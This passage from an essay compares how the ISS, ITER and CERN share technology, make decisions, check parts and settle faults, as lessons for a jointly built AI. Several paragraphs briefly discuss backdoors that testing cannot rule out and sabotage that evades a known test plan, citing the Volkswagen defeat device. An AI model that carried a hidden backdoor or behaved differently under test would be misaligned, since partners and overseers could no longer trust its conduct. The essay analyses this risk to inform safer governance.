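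NASA reminded the Russian Space Agency and the company that received the parts to use them only for the station. The company replied with the location and use of every part, and NASA accepted the answer in good faith. Even this modest check would not work for AI weights, because the recipient could account for one copy and keep another.

A Commerce review in June 1998 noted that NASA had no formal procedure for checking that exported goods were at the right site and being used as intended. NASA then wrote procedures for checking the goods' location but not their use. Commerce still judged the controls adequate overall. GAO was more critical of the audits at Johnson Space Center, where auditors had sent headquarters little more than a list of yes-or-no answers. NASA's own inspector general found that the centre's auditor had not reviewed station exports, though they were a significant part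 of the total. The weaknesses seem to have persisted. A later GAO report, excerpted in NASA Watch's *GAO Cites NASA Technology Access Issues*, found that procedures for foreign visitors and staff at some NASA centres increased the risk of unauthorised access to controlled technology.

Encryption, which the station needs to keep instructions from the ground secure, was the clearest case of treating partners differently. NASA planned to use a common American standard with Europe and Japan, which would have to buy approved hardware and protect the technology as strictly as the United States did. It did not intend to include Russia, and by late 1999 it had not exported any of the technology. American and Russian data would travel through common infrastructure, but each country would use its own encryption, so neither would have to reveal how it protected its commands. NASA officials told GAO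 that both countries preferred this arrangement.

### Shared knowledge at ITER and CERN

ITER's partners wanted knowledge as well as a working reactor, so they agreed to share much more. An annex to the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* distinguishes knowledge the project generates from knowledge the partners already had.

If a Japanese manufacturer invents a better way to wind a magnet while working on ITER, the manufacturer or the Japanese government may own the invention. But Japan must give the other partners a free, irrevocable licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. The others can also use it in commercial fusion plants, though they may have to pay, on terms at least as good as those Japan gives third parties. For uses outside fusion, the ITER agreement's intellectual property annex only encourages the partners to make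 deals.

A method that the manufacturer invented before ITER counts as "background" intellectual property and remains the manufacturer's. If the project needs the method to build, run or repair the machine, the partners still get a free licence to use it for public research, unless it is a trade secret or confidential know-how. In that case, the ITER Organization may use the information to build and maintain the reactor but must keep it confidential. Another partner that wants the technology for its own research has to seek a commercial arrangement, and the manufacturer can then sell that partner the finished part while keeping the method secret. So even at ITER, a country can supply a magnet without fully explaining how its industry makes one.

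Article 20 allows the partners to use anything they receive or generate through ITER only for peaceful purposes, and bars them from passing it to outsiders for nuclear weapons or any other military use. The restriction does not apply to technology that a partner develops independently. This is reasonable, since the partners had fusion programmes of their own, but a government accused of misusing ITER's results could easily claim that it had developed the technology itself. As on the space station, national export laws override any duty to transfer technology, and a partner's withdrawal does not cancel the licences it has granted.

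CERN's convention bars the laboratory from work for military requirements and requires it to publish its experimental and theoretical results or make them generally available. ITER must also make its scientific results widely available, but may first allow time for patent protection. CERN's rule avoids most disputes about which member may see what, because outsiders can read the results too. The rule would not suit a project whose main result was dangerous to publish.

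### How far military value explains secrecy

These differences suggest that states share technology when it has little military value. Rocketry seems to fit this pattern, since a rocket that can launch a satellite can be adapted to carry a warhead. A report to President Lyndon Johnson on possible cooperation with the Soviet Union, reproduced by The Black Vault, warned that space technology was "in some measure interchangeable" with technology of military interest.

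The United States kept tight rules even for commercial launches. When American companies sent satellites up on foreign rockets, their licences limited the technical data they could provide and kept foreign staff away from American hardware. GAO (1999), a separate report on satellite exports, cited government documents that recorded monitoring problems and unauthorised transfers of technology. LegiStorm's *Export Controls* (1999), a summary of that report, notes that Congress was worried about reports that American firms had given China technology that could improve its ballistic missiles. The interface between a satellite and its rocket is fairly simple, but that was evidently not enough protection, and someone also had to monitor what the engineers told each other.

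Fusion has fewer direct military uses, and ITER's partners share its results much more freely. They still needed Article 20, because they did not think fusion harmless. ITER's exceptions for trade secrets also show that partners hold back knowledge for commercial reasons. A company that hopes to sell magnets for future power stations has good reason to guard its methods, even if they have no military use.

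Political relations also matter. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment described a dispute in Britain over whether Inmarsat, an international satellite organisation, could use the Soviet Proton rocket. Some in the West did not want Soviet engineers working closely with Western engineers who also worked on military projects. Thirteen years later NASA relied on a Proton to launch Zarya. The rocket was no less useful to a military, but Moscow was now a partner. Some restrictions remained even between allies. The same study cites a complaint in a West German government report about two cases in which the United States had denied a German company access to important space findings.

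Governments also find it hard to decide what counts as militarily sensitive. A 1982 report from the National Academy of Sciences found the Pentagon's list of critical technologies so long that it recommended "a drastic streamlining." One machine can also contain parts of very different sensitivity. The guides on a docking ring revealed little, while the rocket that launched it was closely related to a missile.

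Military value therefore seems to be a fair guide to how much design knowledge partners will share, but a poor guide to whether they can build something together. The station's partners built it with some of their most sensitive technology by exchanging working parts and keeping many of the designs to themselves. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips to China, so an AI project would probably face similar limits on sharing designs. But exchanging parts without sharing the designs would suit a neutral AI badly. An American engineer could measure whether a Soviet docking ring fitted and absorbed enough force without knowing how its shock absorbers worked. No comparable measurement can rule out a backdoor in a model, so each side would want to see much more of how the other had made its part.

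## Who makes the decisions

A partner that does not share its designs retains some control over them, because others cannot easily redesign a part without knowing how it works inside. The space station's partners accepted this and left each agency in charge of most of its own hardware. ITER and CERN each gave a central staff more authority over the design, and each has a council where its members decide the larger questions.

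### NASA's lead on the space station

Under Article 7 of the station treaty in the Tractatenblad, NASA manages the programme as a whole, makes the parts work as one system, sets the overall safety requirements and coordinates operations. The other agencies manage their own programmes and help NASA with these tasks. All the agencies aim for consensus, and when they can't reach it, the treaty leaves the matter to separate memoranda between NASA and each of the others.

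NASA and the Russian Space Agency's *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* (1998) sets out different procedures for designing the station and for running it.

A control board chaired by NASA decides the International Space Station's technical requirements, interfaces and order of assembly. The chair must try for consensus but can decide without it. Russia can then appeal to a committee with one American and one Russian co-chair, who must decide together. Until they do, Russia need not apply the chair's decision to its own modules, though NASA may apply it to NASA's. The committee has no tie-breaker, so NASA can't force Russia to alter its modules.

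The Multilateral Coordination Board is the highest body for operations. All five agencies have a seat on it, and NASA again chairs it. The Board approves a yearly plan for running and using the station. Two panels prepare the plan by consensus and refer whatever they can't settle to the Board. If the Board can't agree in the time available, its chair may decide, but not on political questions, such as whether a proposed use is peaceful. The Board also can't take away rights that the memorandum gives a partner. A partner that disputes a decision may hold off on applying it to its own elements while consultations continue.

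Those consultations start with officials and move up to the heads of the two agencies, then to governments. The governments can agree to mediation or arbitration, but neither can force the other to accept it. If they still disagree, no one has the authority to settle a political question, although NASA can decide technical and operational ones within the limits of what it can do to its own hardware.

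NASA has more authority in an emergency in orbit. The agencies first follow their prepared procedures, and consult if none fits. If there is no time to consult, or they can't agree fast enough, NASA makes the decisions needed to protect the station and crew. Even then, it must follow a process that the partners agreed on in advance.

Russia's vote was no stronger than those of the Western partners. NASA and ESA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) gives the European Space Agency almost the same deadlock rules as Russia. Russia got better terms for using the station. It kept all the space in its own laboratories, while Europe kept 51 per cent of its laboratory, and Russia received half the crew places while the station had a crew of three. The right to hold off also gave Russia more leverage, because the station could fly without a European laboratory but not without Russian engines.

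### A paying passenger

In April 2001, the Multilateral Coordination Board considered Russia's plan to take Dennis Tito, an American businessman who was paying for the trip, to the station on a Soyuz. According to the Board's decision paper (2001), the other four partners objected that Tito had not completed the training in the partners' draft guidelines, that the visit would come at a busy time for the crew, and that legal questions were still open.

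Russia formally requested an exemption on 20 April, and the Board granted it unanimously on 24 April. Russia and Tito accepted more safety training, terms on liability and limited access to the non-Russian modules. NASA reduced the resident crew's work during the visit to essential tasks and a little research. The partners committed to finishing their general criteria for such passengers by June.

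The Board's chair did not have to overrule any of the partners. Russia was allowed to fly Tito to the station, under conditions the other partners wanted. The rocket, the capsule and the module he trained to live in were all Russian, which probably mattered more than the Board's voting rules.

### Command and law in orbit

The crew has one commander, who can come from any partner state. The crew's full code of conduct appears in American regulations (eCFR, *Space Flight*). It allows the commander to use "any reasonable and necessary means" to do the job, but only under the direction of a flight director on the ground. The commander can change the daily routine without asking permission first to do urgent safety work, deal with an unexpected problem or carry out a critical operation. Each partner had to approve the code before it could send anyone to live on the station. The Board approves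 the disciplinary policy, under which a crew member who breaks the code might lose a future flight.

Criminal law on the station mostly follows nationality, so each state may prosecute its own citizens wherever they are on board. If a Russian cosmonaut injured an American or damaged an American module, the United States could ask Russia to consult. It could then prosecute the cosmonaut if Russia agreed or did not give an assurance within 90 days that it would put the case to its own authorities. Patent law follows the module instead, so an invention made in the Japanese laboratory counts as made in Japan. These rules let the partners share a crew without writing a common legal code.

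### ITER's Council and Director-General

ITER has no lead partner. Its highest body under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* is a Council. Each of the seven members sends up to four representatives to the Council, which normally meets twice a year and elects its own chair.

At ITER, the decisions that require unanimity include appointing the Director-General, setting the total budget, changing how the members share the cost, admitting a new member and recommending amendments to the agreement. India can block any of these as easily as Europe can. On most other matters, including the annual budget, senior appointments and additions to the technical design, the members try to reach consensus and hold a weighted vote if they fail.

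Each member's voting weight in the ITER Council must reflect its contribution. The ITER agreement leaves the exact weights and the majority needed to the Council's rules of procedure, which the members had to adopt unanimously. If the weights match the members' shares of the construction cost, Europe has by far the largest vote but still needs at least one other member's support to pass a decision.

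As host, Europe can also veto Council decisions on nuclear safety, licensing and environmental protection. ITER must obey French law in these areas.

ITER's Director-General serves for five years and can stay for up to five more. The job includes preparing budgets for the Council, appointing most of the staff, taking responsibility for safety and checking that components are fit for use. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government. But the people who order most of the components work for the members' domestic agencies, and the agreement gives the Director-General no power to appoint them, dismiss them or control their budgets.

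### The 2013 assessment and the 2015 reforms

This gap between responsibility and authority caused serious trouble. According to ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report*, the Council appoints an outside assessor every two years to examine ITER's management. An American firm led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, carried out the 2013 assessment, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014).

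The New Yorker obtained and published the summary, which warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reported that Madia's team thought ITER's leadership was weak and lacked urgency. The last official schedule, from 2008, gave 2019 as the completion date, and by 2014 few people believed it. The team wanted a new Director-General soon, at most half as many senior managers, simpler procedures, and stronger systems engineering, which is the work of making all the parts function together.

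Madia's team found that ITER's central staff did not treat the domestic agencies' success as necessary to their own. Jean Jacquinot, a scientific adviser at France's Atomic Energy Commission, similarly complained to Science (2014) that the central organisation and the seven agencies communicated poorly and were not the single project team they should have been. The weak schedule also made it harder for governments to plan. GAO concluded that the US Department of Energy could not set a firm baseline for the American contribution, partly because its estimates depended on an unreliable international schedule.

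Nationality complicated appointments at ITER. The Director-General, Osamu Motojima, told Physics Today that he had sometimes been unable to give key posts to the best-qualified people regardless of nationality. Robert Iotti, the American chair of the ITER Council, thought Motojima had the power to do so but had not always been willing to resist political pressure. Both accounts imply that governments pressed for their own candidates, although the ITER agreement forbids them to influence the staff.

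An Indian team had reported many of the same problems in 2011. Iotti credited the stronger response in 2014 to a change of attitude on the Council, which Madia's team had urged to act like a board of directors. Another reason was probably that Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the American share, was threatening to delete the $150 million that the Obama administration had requested for the next year. The United States was formally one of six junior members, but any member whose legislature can stop paying has some power beyond what the voting rules give it.

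The ITER Council unanimously approved a response to all the recommendations in February 2014. In March 2015 it appointed a new Director-General, Bernard Bigot, and endorsed an action plan, according to the *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union* by Fusion for Energy, Europe's domestic agency. Bigot and the heads of the domestic agencies began meeting as an Executive Project Board to settle problems that involved more than one of their organizations. The Council also created a reserve fund to help pay for design changes. Until then, whichever partner had to rework its part had paid for the change.

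The members made these reforms without rewriting the agreement, so the vetoes and the separate agencies remained. About a year later, a 14-member review committee praised Bigot's leadership and found a "substantial improvement in project performance". But the committee thought trust between the centre and the agencies was "still not deep", according to *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* in Physics Today. The 2015 reforms clearly had not been enough, as the project needed another reorganisation within a decade. *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi, 2025) credits the recent gains in speed and cost to later reforms, including changes to major contracts, though Barabaschi runs ITER and is assessing his own work.

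### CERN's equal votes

Each member state has one vote in the CERN Council, although the richer states pay much more. Germany, the largest contributor, has the same vote as Greece. A simple majority is enough for most decisions. The budget needs two-thirds of the states voting, and the appointment of a Director-General needs two-thirds of all the members. In practice the Council tries to get as close to unanimity as possible.

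CERN's staff, like ITER's, are not allowed to take instructions from governments. But CERN's staff also do the purchasing, which ITER leaves mostly to its members' domestic agencies. CERN can employ people permanently, while ITER appoints its staff for up to five years at a time. A long-serving engineer is more likely to remember why colleagues made a choice, and may have less reason to please a government that could offer the next job.

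Equal votes suit CERN partly because its members have fairly similar interests. They want good physics at an affordable price, and a state that loses a vote still gets the results. A rival that lost a vote on what an AI should treat as a treaty violation would have more reason to worry.

### A costly change that one partner opposes

Suppose engineers recommend a design change that will cost several hundred million dollars, and every partner except one of the largest wants it. CERN, ITER and the International Space Station would each handle this dispute differently.

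Suppose NASA wants to change how the American and Russian segments of the space station exchange power, and Russia objects. The treaty requires partners to give early notice of major design changes that could affect the others. NASA takes the proposal to the control board, listens to the objections and approves it. Russia appeals to the joint committee, where the Russian co-chair can block agreement indefinitely. NASA may rebuild its own side of the connection, but this would be pointless if the Russian side no longer matched. It can redesign the American equipment to work with the existing Russian module, offer Russia something in return or drop the change.

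Suppose the United States opposes a change to the design of ITER's reactor. The Director-General submits the new technical documents, and the other members can outvote the United States if the total budget has room for the change. If it doesn't, the Council has to raise the budget, which the United States can veto. Even after losing a vote, the American agency would need Congress to pay for any part it had to rebuild, so the other members could wait years for the component.

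CERN's Council delayed approving the Large Hadron Collider until two of its largest contributors, Germany and Britain, agreed. In June 1994, the other 17 of its 19 member states voted to build the collider. Germany and Britain held out, arguing that France and Switzerland, as hosts, would benefit more than the others and should pay more. Seventeen votes were well over two-thirds, but the Council left the vote open. Germany and Britain agreed that December, after the hosts had offered extra money and CERN had accepted a tight budget and a plan to build the collider in two stages.

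A determined major partner can usually delay an expensive change, whatever its formal vote, but how much of the project it can hold up varies. Russia can hold up its own modules on the International Space Station. An ITER member can hold up its own components, while a CERN member can only threaten the budget.

An AI model would be harder to govern the way the station is governed. Russia can leave its modules unchanged while NASA alters others because the modules are separate objects. Two states that trained one model would share a single set of weights, and neither could keep half of them unchanged. They might require both sides to approve every change, but then either could block an urgent repair. If they let one side decide alone, the other would have little reason to think the model neutral.

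### Why partners accepted a leader or host

The Western partners in the International Space Station had agreed on American leadership five years before they invited Russia in 1993. Russia joined under much the same rules for resolving deadlocks as Europe because it could not afford to build Mir-2 alone. It is therefore doubtful that Russia's acceptance of NASA's lead shows that a great power will work under a rival if the terms are fair.

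The terms still protected Russia, which kept its own modules and spacecraft, and its own control centre near Moscow with some responsibility for commanding the whole station. Its later behaviour is better evidence that it could accept the arrangement. From the shuttle's last flight in 2011 until 2020, Soyuz was the only spacecraft that could take people to the station. Russia used this position to charge NASA much more for seats, but NASA kept the lead role. Changing that would have required the other partners' consent, so Russia's restraint does not prove that it thought the terms fair.

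The two countries also need each other to bring the station down safely. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S.-Russian ISS Commission* describes a joint plan to start lowering the orbit no earlier than 2028, when an American deorbit craft should be ready and the Russian segment should have enough fuel. If the American craft fails, two Russian Progress vehicles and the Russian segment would bring the station down instead. Europe has nearly the same formal rights as Russia on the Coordination Board, but Atalayar's *Trump and Putin agree to end the International Space Station* called Europe a spectator to the decision.

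Japan and Europe both offered a site for ITER. The United States and South Korea backed Japan, while Russia and China backed Europe. Japan gave way in 2005 but received the right to name the first Director-General, which the partners later extended to the second, Motojima. Europe took on almost half the construction cost. Japan could bargain for compensation because it had a serious alternative to offer, which Russia lacked in the 1993 space station negotiations. The compensation may have had a drawback, since it limited the search for a Director-General to one country.

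The greatest rivals in ITER, the United States, Russia and China, also did not have to accept one another as host, since they all send parts to France. CERN's founders likewise chose Geneva, in neutral Switzerland, over sites in Denmark, France and the Netherlands. Only the space station put Russia under the lead of the United States, its former Cold War adversary, and China has much less reason to accept such terms than Russia had in 1993. A host outside the United States and China, with joint control over major changes, would be closer to what rivals have accepted when they had a choice.

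## Checking parts and settling blame for faults

A partner that has voted for a design still has to check whether the parts that arrive match it. Most of those parts come from factories that the receiving engineers do not run, some in countries whose governments the engineers have reason to distrust. CERN, ITER and the International Space Station use much the same checks. All three have had failures that the checks missed, and the partners then had to work out who was at fault.

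### Specifications, reviews and tests

The partners first agree on a specification, which gives a part's dimensions, the forces it must bear and the conditions it must survive. In design reviews, engineers check the drawings and calculations before anyone builds the part, because correcting a drawing costs far less than correcting a finished part. Acceptance tests then show whether the finished part meets the specification. A large component may be tested at the factory and again after delivery, since it can be damaged on the way or develop a fault in storage.

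ITER's thermal shield, a set of silver-plated panels that keep heat away from the superconducting magnets, went through tests of this kind. *Manufacturing progress of first delivery sector of ITER vacuum vessel thermal shield* (Kang, Nam and colleagues, 2018) describes the factory checks on the first section. Engineers developed an endoscope to look inside welded cooling pipes up to 35 metres long. They also ran two vacuum leak tests to a published standard and took three-dimensional laser scans. A buyer can use such results without trusting the manufacturer much, because another laboratory with the same instruments could repeat the measurements.

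Space hardware is harder to check, because the complete machine may never exist on the ground. American and Soviet engineers could test their docking rings together before the 1975 flight, but Zarya and the first American module, Unity, were first joined in orbit. Each agency certifies that its own equipment meets the station's safety requirements, and NASA reviews the safety of the whole. NASA therefore relies partly on the other agencies' reports about hardware it did not test.

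### The broken magnet support at CERN

On 27 March 2007, engineers at CERN were testing magnets in the tunnel of the Large Hadron Collider when a support inside one of them broke. The magnet was part of an "inner triplet", three magnets that focus the particle beams just before they collide. Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, had assembled nine of these triplets, including a spare.

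The support, made of fibreglass and epoxy, held the magnet's cold inner part in place inside its metal jacket. When the engineers raised the pressure to 20 atmospheres, the gas pushed harder in one direction along the magnet than in the other, and the support could not withstand the difference. Fermilab (2007) reported a week later that its designers had left this force out of their calculations, and that nobody had raised it in four design reviews. Engineers had tested every magnet individually, but never in the arrangement planned for the tunnel.

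Nobody disputed the blame for long. CERN had the broken magnet support in its tunnel, and Fermilab had the design documents. Scientific American's *Particle Collider Magnet Failure Blamed on Faulty Engineering* reports that the two laboratories reviewed the failure independently and both concluded that the support was too weak. Fermilab called the problem "an intrinsic design flaw" in all the triplet magnets it had assembled. Its director, Pier Oddone, said he was dumbfounded that his laboratory had missed "some very simple balance of forces".

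A CERN team, with physicists and engineers from Fermilab and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, then examined the rest of the triplet's mechanical design for hidden defects, according to Fermilab. Japan's KEK laboratory joined the preparations for the repair. Fermilab's *LHC triplet repairs complete* reports that the teams attached four metal cartridges to each magnet assembly to limit its movement. They also fixed design problems in the boxes that supply the magnets with power and coolant, and in the fittings that hold the magnets to the tunnel floor.

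The four reviews that missed the flaw are more worrying than the broken support. Reviewers who start from the same calculations can easily all miss a force that those calculations leave out, so a fifth review might have added little. The pressure test exposed the flaw because it put the magnets in their real arrangement for the first time.

### ITER's misshapen sectors and cracked pipes

ITER found faults in two of its largest components at almost the same time. The steel sectors of the vacuum vessel were slightly misshapen at the edges where engineers would weld them together. According to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*, this made it hard for the automated welding tools to reach the joints and work properly.

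Noh's *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues* (2025) explains that the manufacturers cut the sloping edges on each sector's segments before welding the segments together, and did not allow for how the metal would shrink during welding. ITER's *Vacuum vessel repair* reports that all nine sectors deviated to some degree because South Korea and Europe had used the same welding techniques. Dividing the order between two makers therefore did not protect ITER against a mistake in a method they shared.

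The second fault was in the thermal shield. In November 2021 a helium test detected a leak in a piece that had reached ITER in 2020. NucNet reports that bending and welding had left the cooling pipes under stress, and that traces of chlorine near the welds had attacked the metal. Some cracks were 2.2 millimetres deep. This kind of damage develops slowly, so a pipe could pass a leak test at the factory and still fail in storage.

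Meanwhile, in January 2022, France's nuclear regulator had declined to release a "hold point", a stage ITER could not pass without its approval, so ITER could not start welding the sectors together. The regulator wanted better answers about the misshapen sectors, the radiation shielding and the weight the building would have to carry. ITER still lowered its first module into the assembly pit that May, because it could lift an unwelded module out again.

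ITER had planned to correct the sector's edges in the pit, but it had to remove the module the following year because engineers could not reach the cracked pipes without taking the module apart. World Nuclear News' *ITER component removed for repairs* describes the module's return to the assembly hall. Workers then added weld metal where a sector's edges were too low and machined the edges back to shape. One sector needed about 24 kilograms of new metal.

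ITER was more cautious with the pipes. Engineers had found cracks in three sets of panels but judged that the others were probably at risk too, so ITER decided to replace the pipes on all nine sets, 23 kilometres in total, according to its *Component repair*. In a paper accompanying Noh's presentation, Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues add that before fitting new pipes, workers removed two millimetres of metal from the panels where the old ones had been.

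The defects contributed to ITER's long delay, but they did not set the members against one another in public. Barabaschi, the director-general, said there was "no scandal here" and that such things happened with machines of this kind. He had taken over only in October 2022 and had no earlier decisions at ITER to defend. ITER also had the pipes and sectors on its own site, where specialists could cut samples, examine them under a microscope and measure every edge. The French regulator had no reason to protect either South Korea or Europe, so neither could hope to settle the matter by persuading the other members to overlook it.

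### The space station's computer failure

The International Space Station has no such regulator, and its engineers usually have to investigate faults from the ground, hundreds of kilometres below. On 13 June 2007, computers that controlled guidance and other functions in the Russian segment stopped working. Daimler-Benz had built them in Germany, and Europe had supplied them for the Zvezda module. Shuttle astronauts had unfolded a new solar array on the American side earlier that week, so the fault could have been German, Russian or American.

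Nikolai Sevastyanov, the head of Energia, blamed the Americans. Astronomy's *ISS solar array crashed computers* (2007) reports his explanation that switching on the new panels had caused a surge that "exceeded the permitted norms" and damaged the computers' main and backup power supplies. The timing made this plausible, but it was also convenient for Energia, which was responsible for much of the Russian segment.

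But the crew could test the idea. They worked around the clock on 14 and 15 June, looking for variations in voltage and power quality that might have caused the shutdown, according to Route Fifty's *NASA helps review space station failure* (2007). Meanwhile, the docked shuttle Atlantis helped keep the station pointing the right way. On 15 June two cosmonauts bypassed a faulty power switch and restarted two of the three channels in each computer system, according to *Cosmonauts get some ISS computers working* (2007). The restart showed that most of the computers were intact, so attention turned to the equipment around them.

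By July, American and Russian engineers had narrowed the search to some cables with odd readings and a corroded electronics box, according to Space.com's *Engineers Close in on Source of ISS Computer Crash*. James Oberg, a former NASA mission controller, later read NASA's internal reports on the failure. His IEEE Spectrum article, *Internal NASA Reports Explain Origins of June Computer Crisis*, attributes the failure to condensation in the Russian module. The computers had three channels so that the system could survive the loss of one, but a single spot of corrosion had shut down all three.

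Oberg criticised Russian engineers both for this weakness and for blaming their American partners first. Still, the accusation lasted only weeks. The cosmonauts could open the panels and look, and engineers from both countries had seen the electrical readings. Neither government had to accuse any individual, either.

### The hole in the Soyuz

The next well-known dispute involved an accusation against a person. In late August 2018, controllers noticed the International Space Station was slowly losing air. The crew found a hole about two millimetres wide in a Soyuz spacecraft docked to the Russian segment, and plugged it with gauze and epoxy.

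Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, said within days that somebody had made the hole with a drill. Marks beside it suggested an unsteady hand. A worker on the ground might have drilled into the hull by mistake and hidden the damage with a sealant that later came loose. Rogozin also raised the possibility of sabotage, including in orbit, and Russian newspapers reported that investigators were considering the American crew. The station's commander, the American astronaut Drew Feustel, called the suggestion embarrassing. Rogozin and NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, then agreed to make no further judgements until the investigation ended.

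In December two cosmonauts cut through the spacecraft's outer insulation during a spacewalk, photographed the hole and took samples. The crew went home in the same Soyuz nine days later. The hole was in the front section, which a Soyuz always discards before re-entry, and that section burned up. Most of the remaining evidence, including the samples and the factory's records, was in Russia.

In August 2021 the Russian state news agency TASS published an unnamed Roscosmos official's suggestion that Serena Auñón-Chancellor, an American astronaut who had developed a blood clot during the mission, might have drilled the hole to get home sooner. According to this account, the Americans had refused to take lie-detector tests, and Russia had not been able to examine the tools on board. NASA's leaders rejected the accusation and publicly supported her.

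No public evidence supports the accusation, and parts of it make little sense. Auñón-Chancellor stayed in orbit until the planned end of the mission, and the hole was in the part of the Soyuz that the crew did not need for the descent. The article appeared two weeks after Russia's new Nauka module unexpectedly fired its thrusters and turned the station out of position. It was largely a reply to American criticism of Russia's space programme. In late 2021 Roscosmos passed its findings to law enforcement without publishing them.

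The physical cause was clear within a week, unlike the cause of the computer failure, but the drill mark did not show who had used the drill, when, or why. NASA could not inspect the factory records and Russia said it could not inspect the American tools, so neither agency could convince the other.

### The air leaks in Zvezda

The longest dispute is about a short tunnel in Zvezda, known by its Russian abbreviation PrK, that leads to a docking port for Progress cargo craft. The tunnel has leaked air through small cracks since September 2019. Cosmonauts have patched them repeatedly, but NASA and Roscosmos have never agreed on how dangerous the cracks are.

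A joint commission of American and Russian specialists met in Moscow in September 2024. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S., Russia Disagree on Causes, Risks of Leaks on ISS*, the Russians thought that tiny vibrations had probably caused fatigue cracks in the metal. NASA suspected several causes acting together, including air pressure, stresses left in the metal and the environment. NASA also feared that the tunnel could fail catastrophically, which Roscosmos considered unrealistic. Bob Cabana, a former astronaut who led the American side, said that neither side could prove its case to the other.

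Cabana still called it an engineering problem on which "good engineers should be able to reach a solution". The commission recommended bringing in experts from universities or industry. By that November NASA had done so and was waiting for Russia to do the same.

The agencies did agree on a precaution that required neither to concede the argument. Roscosmos keeps the tunnel closed unless cosmonauts need to reach a Progress, and whenever they open it, the crew closes the hatch between the Russian and American segments. Mike Barratt, an astronaut who had lived with the arrangement, said it was "not a comfortable thing" but the best agreement available.

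For a while the leaks seemed to have stopped. NASA delayed a private crew's flight in June 2025, apparently to check that recent repairs had worked, and told Congress in March 2026 that there were no more leaks. A month later Cabana reported that specialists had narrowed the cause to pump vibration or corrosion cracking, according to *Eliminating air leaks did not remove the problem of cracks*. The specialists still disagreed about the danger.

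At the start of June 2026 the tunnel was losing two pounds (0.9 kilograms) of air a day. Roscosmos decided to cut away a bracket so that cosmonauts could examine a suspected leak behind it. NASA thought the method might weaken the nearby structure and ordered five of the seven people on board into a docked SpaceX Dragon capsule, ready to leave. The five included a Russian, Andrey Fedyaev, who had arrived in that capsule. The other two, both cosmonauts, stayed in the station to do the work.

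Roscosmos called off the cutting about two hours later, after NASA made its concern public, and chose to take more measurements. SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter Due to Russian Segment Air* notes that Roscosmos's own account mentioned only "NASA astronauts" moving to the capsule and left out Fedyaev. Axios' *Why the International Space Station keeps leaking* (2026) reports that Roscosmos also said there was no threat to the crew. Later that month, the chair of NASA's safety panel, Susan Helms, called the leaks "one of the most significant safety risks of the program", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *ASAP Worries About ISS, GAO Wonders What Comes Next*.

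New patches appeared to work. In August a NASA manager, Dana Weigel, said there had been no leaks since cosmonauts fitted them, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). But before the end of the month, Roscosmos ordered weekly checks for leaks and cracks. On 27 October, Wicho (2026) wrote on a Spanish blog that the leak had put the docking port practically out of service. Two days later the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, denied that Russia was mothballing Zvezda. He said the tunnel was working normally and repairs to the leaks were continuing (Kommersant, 2026).

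### Why some disputes ended and others did not

Bad relations between Moscow and Washington are only part of the explanation. The two agencies have kept meeting and sharing results on the leaks through the worst period in relations since the Cold War, and they have moved closer to agreeing on the cause. But they cannot take the cracked metal to a laboratory, because the walls of Zvezda's tunnel are still holding in air. ITER's engineers, by contrast, were able to lift out a whole module and remove its pipes.

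NASA and Roscosmos also have to predict whether a cracked tunnel will fail, whereas CERN and Fermilab had to explain why a support had already broken, and the broken support ruled out some explanations. A wrong prediction would also affect the two agencies differently. Closing the tunnel permanently would deprive Russia of a docking port, while keeping it in use exposes everyone on board to a risk that NASA thinks Roscosmos underestimates.

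Politics seems to matter most when the physical evidence is inconclusive. The drilled hole was consistent with almost any story about who had made it, and the one TASS published in 2021 suited an unrelated quarrel. Sevastyanov's accusation in 2007 also suited Russian interests, but corrosion in a Russian box soon made it untenable. Fermilab could admit a mistake to friendly colleagues without fearing that they would call it sabotage. An American supplier to a joint project with China might hesitate longer before admitting the same mistake.

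### Testing for faults and testing for sabotage

Apart from the unexplained hole, these failures were accidents. Accidental faults arise independently of the test plan, so each additional test has some chance of finding them. But a saboteur who knows the plan can choose a fault that every test on it will miss. For instance, until March 2007 nobody had tested Fermilab's magnets as they would be arranged in the tunnel. A saboteur could have added a weakness that appeared only in that arrangement, and four design reviews might have missed it, just as they missed the accidental one.

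For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test conditions and reduced pollution only then. The cars passed even though regulators were measuring the right gases with good instruments. Researchers discovered the higher emissions by testing the cars on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect test conditions.

Finding a fault also does not show that somebody caused it on purpose. Chlorine on a cooling pipe causes the same cracks whether a worker was careless or malicious. Investigators who suspect malice need other evidence, such as records of who handled the part and when. A project can guard against sabotage by restricting access, sealing parts after inspection, choosing samples at random and keeping some tests secret from the maker. Arms inspectors use several of these precautions to protect their measuring equipment.

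CERN, ITER and the International Space Station could manage with less protection against their own partners than a jointly built AI would need, because a partner that sabotaged the shared machine would usually harm itself. Russian cosmonauts breathe the same air as Americans, and an ITER member that ruined a magnet would ruin a reactor it had helped pay for. But an AI with a backdoor could keep working for both sides while secretly favouring one.

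## What happened when relations broke down

A state that would hurt itself by sabotaging a shared machine would often also hurt itself by leaving. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 tested this at all three projects. CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes, but ITER kept Russia as a full member, and Russians and Americans continued to live together on the International Space Station.

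### CERN lets an agreement lapse

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member state, and its institutes worked on experiments under a cooperation agreement. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion of Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna.

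On 8 March 2022 the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) records that by the end of the month CERN had also stopped exchanging money, materials and staff with Russia and refused to take on new people from Russian institutes. Work already under way continued within these limits.

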